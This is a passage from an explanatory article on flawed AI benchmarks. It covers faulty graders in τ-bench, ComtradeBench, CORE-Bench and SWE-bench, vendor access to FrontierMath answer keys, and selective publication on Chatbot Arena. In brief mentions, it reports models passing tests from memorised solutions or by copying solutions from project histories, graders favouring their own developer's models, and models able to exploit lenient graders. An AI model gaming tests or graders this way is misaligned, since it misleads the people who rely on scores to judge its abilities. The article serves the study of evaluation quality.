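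This fault does not affect the first score that τ-bench returns, which is the one its own software uses, so these results do not mean that published scores are 29 points too high. However, the grader also adds the reference solution's actions to the record of what the agent did. Chen cites a report of such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in the public archive of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. In 58 of them, the record shows a complete correct sequence although the agent had called no tools, so a researcher studying those records would credit the agent with actions that the grader added.

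Chen also built a set of checks for graders and tested them by planting faults. Some checks use cases with known answers, so an episode that accomplishes nothing must fail and the reference solution must pass. The checks caught 54 of the 57 planted faults that had a detectable effect. They missed a grader that hid its own crashes, in all three settings where Chen planted it, and they cannot detect the loose matching of numbers.

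### A script that nearly matched the leading models

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. An agent has to download trade-style records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean set. Kimi and Claude each averaged 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

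The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, so the model only filled in a template.

The scorer never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It awarded most of its "correctness" points if the number of submitted rows matched the number the agent had reported. As a result, invented records scored 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as correct ones. An empty file with well-formed paperwork scored 0.648, while correct records lost 0.398 if the accompanying report contradicted them.

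For the repair, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave the decisions back to the model and scored the records against the true set with a measure called F₁:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. To find out whether both changes were necessary, they ran seven models on one task with each combination of scaffold and scorer. Four of the seven show the pattern:

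| Scaffold and scorer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scaffold, old scorer | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Old scaffold, F₁ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model decides, old scorer | 0.948 | 0.768 | 0.614 | 0.523 |
| Model decides, F₁ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

With the old scaffold, all the models submitted identical files, and a better scorer just gave them all full marks. When the models made the decisions, the old scorer put GPT-5 well below Sonnet, although both had submitted perfect records. It also gave Llama, which had submitted none, more than half marks.

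Across five tasks, the eight models' scores then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama collected most of the records when the scaffold handled the bookkeeping but submitted an empty file without that help, so its zero is weak evidence of how well it copes with a faulty service.

The old scorer had also produced a false research finding. Before the experiment, the team registered a prediction that steadily worsening conditions would harm agents more than constant conditions of the same average difficulty. With the old scorer, GPT-5's results confirmed this (a difference of 0.011, p = 0.034). When the team scored the same runs against the true records, the difference disappeared.

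The team's checks of two other benchmarks found no grading errors. On all 400 entries tested, the function-calling benchmark BFCL accepted the correct call and rejected four kinds of wrong call. τ-bench's official scorer correctly failed a corrupted database entry and a wrong answer, which is consistent with Chen's finding that its first verdict is sound.

A harness can compute a correct verdict and still record the wrong one. Gilda and Gilda built a harness for comparing agents on machine-learning research, with one part written in Python and another in Go. A default value in one part masked the verdict computed by the other, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Neither their software tests nor reading the output revealed the error. They found it only by examining the database in detail.

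### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and told the team about the result and about several grading errors. Its account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, and the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard give these scores:

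| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Claude Code, after manual regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 95% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | None published |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | None published |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | None published |

Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points, and regrading raised it by another 17. The scaffold change alone was enough to reverse the order of the two Opus models. Regrading led the team to declare the benchmark solved.

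One of the grading errors came from a sensible precaution. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. The usual formula for three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* is

m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3).

If the code gives exactly the same number every time, *s* is zero and the interval has no width. The grader then marks an answer wrong if it differs in the last decimal place because the agent's computer rounded differently. Other tasks were vague enough to have a valid reading that the answer key did not accept. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers correct on eight affected tasks and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online.

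When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to trigger grading errors. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by correct methods the team had not anticipated. Before the regrading, the grader had rejected between a sixth and a fifth of the model's correct answers.

The 95% is not directly comparable with the other scores in the table, because the leaderboard shows a manual result only for Opus 4.5. The team describes rechecking answers that the grader had rejected, which could raise the score but not lower it, and describes no similar check of answers that the grader had accepted.

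### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests check implementation details that the task does not require. In one task, a diagram tool has to be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails before any test runs. In another 26, the tests check for features missing from the description. A task based on the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

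The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard, so it cannot be extended to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this apparent slowdown may have been due to models approaching that limit.

Some models did pass tests that seemed impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 such tasks. One requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce fixes or task details from memory. A model that has seen the answer can therefore pass an overly strict test that fails a model working only from the description. The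 false-failure rate depends on the model's training data, and a higher score may just mean more exposure to the benchmark.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers reported tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

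The best models had reached 80.3% on those tasks. Even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed about a third of the broken ones, through weak tests, good guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

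### OpenAI's grader for GDPval

SWE-bench's tests are public, so anyone can repeat OpenAI's audits. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, is harder to check. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had industry experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. It published 220 tasks and offered an experimental automated grading service on its website, but said the service was not a full substitute for the experts.

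The automated grader runs on GPT-5. Each comparison scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over all comparisons. The automated grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts and an expected 50% for two graders choosing win or loss at random. Agreement was lower on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which OpenAI links to evidence that models favour their own responses. OpenAI also excluded 12 tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, for instance because it had no internet access.

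Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of tests hosted by the UK government, includes a *GDPval* test that outsiders can run themselves. They upload the finished files and use a web form to ask OpenAI to grade them. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 47.3%, give or take 6.2 points. On OpenAI's own leaderboard, it scored 31.9% counting only wins and 34.6% counting wins and ties.

A GPT-5 grader that favoured GPT-5 would produce a gap in this direction. But Inspect Evals also gave the model different tools than OpenAI did, and either difference could explain the gap. To separate the two effects, experts and the automated grader would have to mark the same files. Inspect Evals lets users replace OpenAI's grader with their own.

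Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks but compares models with one another and leaves out the professional's work. For most comparisons, it picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 as the judge.

| | OpenAI's expert comparison | OpenAI's automated grader | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the model's work with | A professional's | A professional's | Another model's |
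| Judge | Industry experts | GPT-5 | Models from three vendors |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Average score | Elo rating |

An Elo rating rises when a model beats strong opponents. It ranks models but does not show whether any of them matches a professional, which GDPval set out to measure. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Using several judges dilutes any bias a judge has towards its own developer's models, but Anthropic has a model on the panel while Meta and Kimi have none. Artificial Analysis tested a similar panel for this bias on its legal benchmark and found little.

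### Who can correct a closed grader

There are good reasons to keep a grader private. SWE-bench Verified hid its tests from models during a run, but models had learned the tests and solutions from the internet. Publishing a judge's instructions shows developers which style it rewards, and a model can deliberately exploit a lenient grader. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI argued for privately written tasks marked by trained reviewers, despite the cost.

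People found the errors in τ-bench, ComtradeBench, CORE-Bench and SWE-bench because they could read the grader's code or the answers it had marked. When only the owner can run a grader, an outsider can still test it by submitting work of known quality. An empty file and a set of invented records would have exposed the fault in ComtradeBench's scorer. This method would have missed τ-bench's fault, because the first verdict was correct. It would reveal an overly strict test only if the outsider happened to submit a correct solution that the test rejects, and the outsider would not know from a bare "fail" why it was rejected.

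Only the owner of a closed grader can correct its labels and rescore earlier models. An owner that also sells a model has more reason to investigate that model's surprising failures than its surprising successes. OpenAI's first audit, for example, started from problems that o3 had failed. But its second also looked for tests that were too easy to pass, and OpenAI publicly reversed advice it had given less than five months before. Both benchmarks were public, however, so someone else could have announced the faults if OpenAI had not.

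Unannounced corrections also cause trouble, because old and new scores look comparable when they are not. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same tasks as version 4.0 but updated checks, and readers can tell from the new version number that something changed. If a vendor changes a closed grader without saying so, outsiders may notice only that scores have moved and could easily attribute the difference to the models.

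OpenAI could reduce these problems for GDPval without publishing the grader. If it released the grader's and the experts' verdicts on a fixed set of submissions, outsiders could estimate how often the two disagree for each vendor's models. Releasing the grader's verdicts on the same submissions after every update would show whether the grader had changed.

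## FrontierMath and a vendor's ownership of the answer keys

OpenAI owns the core of FrontierMath, unlike the coding benchmarks it audited. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians. It contains several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, which the model submits as a short Python program so that a computer can mark it. The easiest problems, in Tier 1, are about as hard as mathematics olympiad problems. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025, contains research problems that can take an expert weeks.

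### The contract and its late disclosure

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public did not know that OpenAI was involved.

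Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the statements and solutions for 250 of them, but receives only the statements for the other 50, which form a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

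Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published these terms, so nobody had used the set to check o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying for their work. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI told only some. *The Decoder* reports that most believed only Epoch AI would use the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some mathematicians might have refused to contribute if they had known, because they did not want to help a company make its models more capable. One contributor replied that OpenAI had been an obvious guess from the start. That contributor had drafted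 an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and was later glad to have stayed.

Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and their access to data. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 in July 2025 and had no say over publication.

### What a vendor can do with an answer key

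OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath material, according to The Decoder. Training is the most obvious misuse of an answer key, because a model can learn to reproduce the answers without learning to solve similar problems. A vendor can also use a key without adding any of the problems to the training data.

| Use | What the vendor needs | Agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|
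| Training the model on the problems | Statements and solutions | Prohibits it |
| Choosing between versions of a model | Statements and final answers | Does not mention it |
| Tuning the scaffold | Statements and final answers | Does not mention it |
| Learning which topics to work on | Statements only | Does not mention it |

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data in developing o1 or o3. Taken literally, his statement rules out every use in the table for those two models, but it does not cover later ones.

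Choosing between model versions and tuning a scaffold are hard to distinguish from ordinary testing, because in each case the vendor runs a model on the problems and looks at the score. The vendor gains an advantage by repeating this many times and keeping whatever scored best. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* gives the example of a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of a solution. Without training on any of the problems, OpenAI could use FrontierMath to check whether such a grader recognises good reasoning.

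Selection alone has a limited effect on the score. Suppose a vendor tests ten versions of a model on 180 problems, and each version can solve 20% of problems like these. The standard error of one score is about three points, and the best of ten independent scores would be about 4.6 points too high on average. Scores on the same problems tend to rise and fall together, so the real excess would be smaller. Reporting the best score could make a model that solves 20% of problems appear to solve 24%, but it could not make one that solves 2% appear to solve 25%.

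Repeated testing can also help a vendor find changes that make its models better at mathematics in general. The score is then accurate, but rivals without the key lack a development tool that the vendor has. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that this matters much, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar test with little delay.

OpenAI's access to the answer key is not evidence that it misused the key. A vendor that trains on a good test loses a way to measure its own progress, so such training is unlikely, according to the post. Outsiders can't observe a company's private experiments, and a written promise would be as hard to verify as a verbal one, but outsiders can look for signs of misuse in the scores.

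### The two scores for o3

Epoch AI published results for the released version of o3 on 18 April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that the model scored about 10%, compared with the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had shown a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

Several innocent explanations could account for the difference in scores. OpenAI tested o3 four months before releasing it, so the two tests may have used different versions. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold, more computation or different problems. An early set contained 180 problems, and Epoch AI's tests used 290. Glazer also pointed out that OpenAI's announcements gave two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The lower scores were close to Epoch AI's results.

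The difference in problem sets cannot plausibly account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 had solved none of the 110 others, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had taken ten problems out of the private set to publish them, but even if o3 had solved all ten, the remaining 35 correct answers would give 35/290, or 12%.

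A difference in computation is better supported by the evidence. Glazer had the transcripts of the high-scoring o3-mini run and described them as extremely long, with the model repeatedly catching its own errors and backtracking. Epoch AI's harness allowed models far fewer tokens. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit from 100,000 to a million tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out.

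If OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers, the scores from its own test and Epoch AI's should have been closer. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in both tests, and a model that has memorised answers scores well no matter who tests it, unless the vendor releases a different version from the one it tested. Tuning a scaffold on the problems could produce this gap, because Epoch AI did not have OpenAI's scaffold. A large compute budget without tuning could also produce it, and the long transcripts make that explanation more likely.

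### Scores on exposed and held-out problems

The most direct test for misuse is to compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI has the solutions to with its scores on problems OpenAI lacks the solutions to. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | OpenAI lacks the solutions |
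|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what memorising answers would produce. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's results that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI had seen, but Epoch AI found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant.

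These comparisons are too small to exclude a moderate advantage. The standard error of GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point difference on Tiers 1–3 is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points. The true difference could therefore be anything from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the exposed ones.

The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier. If the two sets were equally hard, a difference as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. An easier holdout could hide a benefit from exposure. Testing rivals' models on both sets could settle this, because their developers have none of the solutions. If a Google model also solved the held-out problems more than twice as often as the exposed ones, GPT-5.2 Pro's results would show no sign of a benefit from OpenAI's access. Epoch AI did not report rivals' scores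 separately for the two sets when it published these results.

The two holdouts also differ in strength. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could hire mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it lacks. In Tier 4, Epoch AI did not give OpenAI even the statements of the 20 held-out problems, but they became semi-private once testing began because Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website.

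Anthropic's results are indirect evidence that access to the private problems or their solutions was not decisive. Anthropic had no such access, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both leaderboards for the revised benchmark in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed errors in 10% to be cautious, and estimated that another 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

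More errors emerged as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found one Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader and another with a faulty statement. It reran the misstated problem on every model that had scored above 10%, including those from companies other than OpenAI. Five OpenAI models or settings gained credit for one or both problems.

A systematic review followed. henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says that OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked them. On 11 May, Epoch AI added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the revised benchmark on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath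 Tier 4 (v2)* gives these totals:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Remaining | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems are 42% of the original 350. If a share *e* of problems reject the right answer, a model that solves everything scores

1 − e = 1 − 147/350 = 58%.

That is the lowest the ceiling could have been, because some errors probably didn't affect the right answer. On Tiers 1–3, where 128 of the 300 problems had errors, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% may have been close to the maximum. In its October estimate, Epoch AI had attributed 30% of the benchmark to errors and excessive difficulty combined, but errors alone could account for all of that 30%.

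Epoch AI reports that scores rose "across the board" after the revision and that the ranking of models stayed similar. One would expect both results if the faulty problems had penalised most models by similar amounts.

Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark of 2,500 questions from many academic fields, had the same problem. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts and AI models check each question, answer and explanation. They found 641 items sound, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Only 624 of the revised items needed a change to the question or answer. The rest had faults only in the explanation, which does not affect scores.

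| Model | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

The revision broke a tie but otherwise left the order unchanged. It did change the gaps between models, and Gemini's lead over DeepSeek's model shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but the revision does not appear to have favoured Qwen, whose gain was slightly below average.

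The results also show that a model can still be marked correct on a faulty item. On items whose question or answer later changed, the models scored between 8% and 20% before the revision and between 43% and 52% after it. If FrontierMath's errors had a similar effect, a perfect solver would have scored somewhat above 58%.

Both reviews used AI models to find suspect items, which may have made the revised scores slightly too high. An answer key stands out when several models agree on a different answer, but not when it contains the same mistake the models make. Human experts made the final decisions in both cases, but they had less reason to look closely at unflagged items.

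FrontierMath's wrong answer keys could provide another way to test whether a model was trained on the answers. A model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistakes, which a model that works out the problems is unlikely to do. Epoch AI could count how often OpenAI's models gave the old, wrong answers to exposed problems and compare that with rivals' models. The rise in scores after the revision suggests that models were often giving correct answers that the old key rejected, but Epoch AI would need to publish the counts for OpenAI's models to settle the point.

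### Whether restricted access delayed the discovery

In the nineteen months between FrontierMath's launch and its revision, only Epoch AI, the contributing mathematicians and OpenAI could compare a stored answer with a worked solution. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the private problems to anyone else. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, is public, and independent readers were reporting errors in it before Zhai and colleagues began their full revision.

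Even when a benchmark is public, its errors may not be found quickly. Anyone could read the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI did not publish its audit of them until 2026. One of FrontierMath's published samples contained a formula that made no sense as written, and apparently nobody reported it for four months. Checking a single problem can take a specialist hours or days, so few people do it unpaid.

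Weak models were probably a bigger obstacle to finding the errors than secrecy was. As with CORE-Bench, faulty keys were hard to notice while the best models solved so few problems. Epoch AI could not have run its 2026 review in 2024, because no model could then find errors in research mathematics reliably enough to direct the experts. But by late 2025, models were solving enough of the problems for their rejected answers to be worth checking, and a wider group of readers might have found the errors some months sooner.

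The restriction affected who could learn of the errors first. When its model failed an exposed problem, OpenAI could look up the solution and see whether the model or the key was wrong, but Anthropic and Google could not. While the errors remained, OpenAI could know that its models were better than their published scores, whereas its rivals had to accept their own low scores as accurate.

### GPT-6 Astra and the end of Tier 4

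When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the revised version. Part of the rise from GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% comes from the repaired problems, but readers can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and do not count, so Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41, and Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8% in the same table is 36. Suppose Astra solved every problem Fable 5.1 did and four more. If the two models were equally able, the probability that all four differences would favour the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight, so Astra's lead is not statistically significant.

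OpenAI gave no separate scores for exposed and held-out problems, but Astra failed only one problem, so the split can hardly matter. The original Tier 4 had 20 held-out problems. Even if all seven that Epoch AI removed were among them, 13 would remain, and Astra must have solved at least 12, which it could not have done by memorising the exposed solutions. This assumes that OpenAI has not since obtained the held-out solutions, and Epoch AI says only that the company has exclusive access to "a subset" of the revised benchmark.

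Astra also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, henry reports. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had relied on numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The resemblance is impressive if OpenAI had never seen his solution, but it is weaker evidence of Astra's ability if the problem was one of the exposed ones, because a model trained on the solution would also produce something close to it.

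Epoch AI has since introduced a test that has no answer key. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two. No vendor can own or leak solutions that nobody has found, but an error in translating a conjecture into Lean could still make a task trivial or impossible.

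## Chatbot Arena and the choice of which results to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. Visitors write the questions and decide which answer is better, so there is no answer key for a vendor to own. Vendors can still influence their scores, because they may test several versions of a model in private before choosing one to release. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now run by a company called Arena, which reports annualised revenue of $100 million (Arena, 2026).

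### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the pair, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A or B, declaring a tie or rating both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A simple count of wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength and finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It can compare two models that never met, through the opponents they share. On the published scale, if R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models and ties are ignored, the probability that a voter prefers A is

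P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 10 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model 51.4% of the time, compared with 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Because small leads are uncertain, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own.

Voters have biases, as other graders do. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from chats that started with one model and that Arena turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation so that neither advantage counts towards a model's strength.

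### Private tests and unequal shares of the data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The records left out private tests, so between January and March 2025 the researchers used a program to open 5,864 comparisons and ask each model to identify itself. Chatbot Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the ratings.

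Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rises to 43 with the separate leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are estimates because they rely on the models' replies about their own identity. Two of Meta's 27 rest on a single reply each, and replies from a model that another company had built from Meta's Llama might also contain Meta's name. They also could not see the private variants' scores. The counts show that Meta had many results to choose from, but they don't measure how many points it gained by choosing.

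Each comparison also gives the vendor a real user's prompt, which it can use to improve its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The shares differed partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. On one day in February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 comparisons they sampled, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 5 of 151. The shares also differed because vendors serving their own models saw every prompt sent to those models, while vendors relying on another host could request only a fifth of the data involving theirs.

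LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the share of fully open-source models at 8.9% and counted open-weight models separately. The two categories together made up 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure.

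To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

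| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the experiment used no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with rankings from human votes, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations. The experiment is good evidence that training on these conversations helps a model with Arena-style prompts and does little for its general knowledge, but it does not show how many rating points a vendor would gain.

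Old prompts are useful partly because users repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. In July 2025, LMArena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which now removes about 10% of votes.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Users' questions kept changing, with the share of prompts in Russian, for example, rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that leaves early keeps a rating based on the older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

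### The gain from publishing the best of 27

Publishing only the best of several variants inflates a rating in the same way as reporting only the best of several prompts. Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a rating based on *n* votes, against opponents of similar strength, as

SE ≈ 347 / √n.

With 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points. Suppose that a vendor tests 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. Any one of them has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of 27 such scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true rating:

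expected gain = 2.0 × 6.3 ≈ 13 points.

The model has not improved, and voters comparing it with an unselected variant would have no preference, yet the published ratings would imply that they choose it 51.9% of the time. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the expected gain would be 22 points.

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.85 standard errors for three to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For fifty variants with 3,000 votes each, the gain is 14 points. LMArena's simulation gave about 11, and an approximation that Singh and colleagues use, which overstates the average, gives 17.7. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the gain from testing identical variants.

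Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about the gain from testing variants that differ in quality. They simulated such a case and found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical objection, replies that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. That is correct, since a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the variants' measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points.

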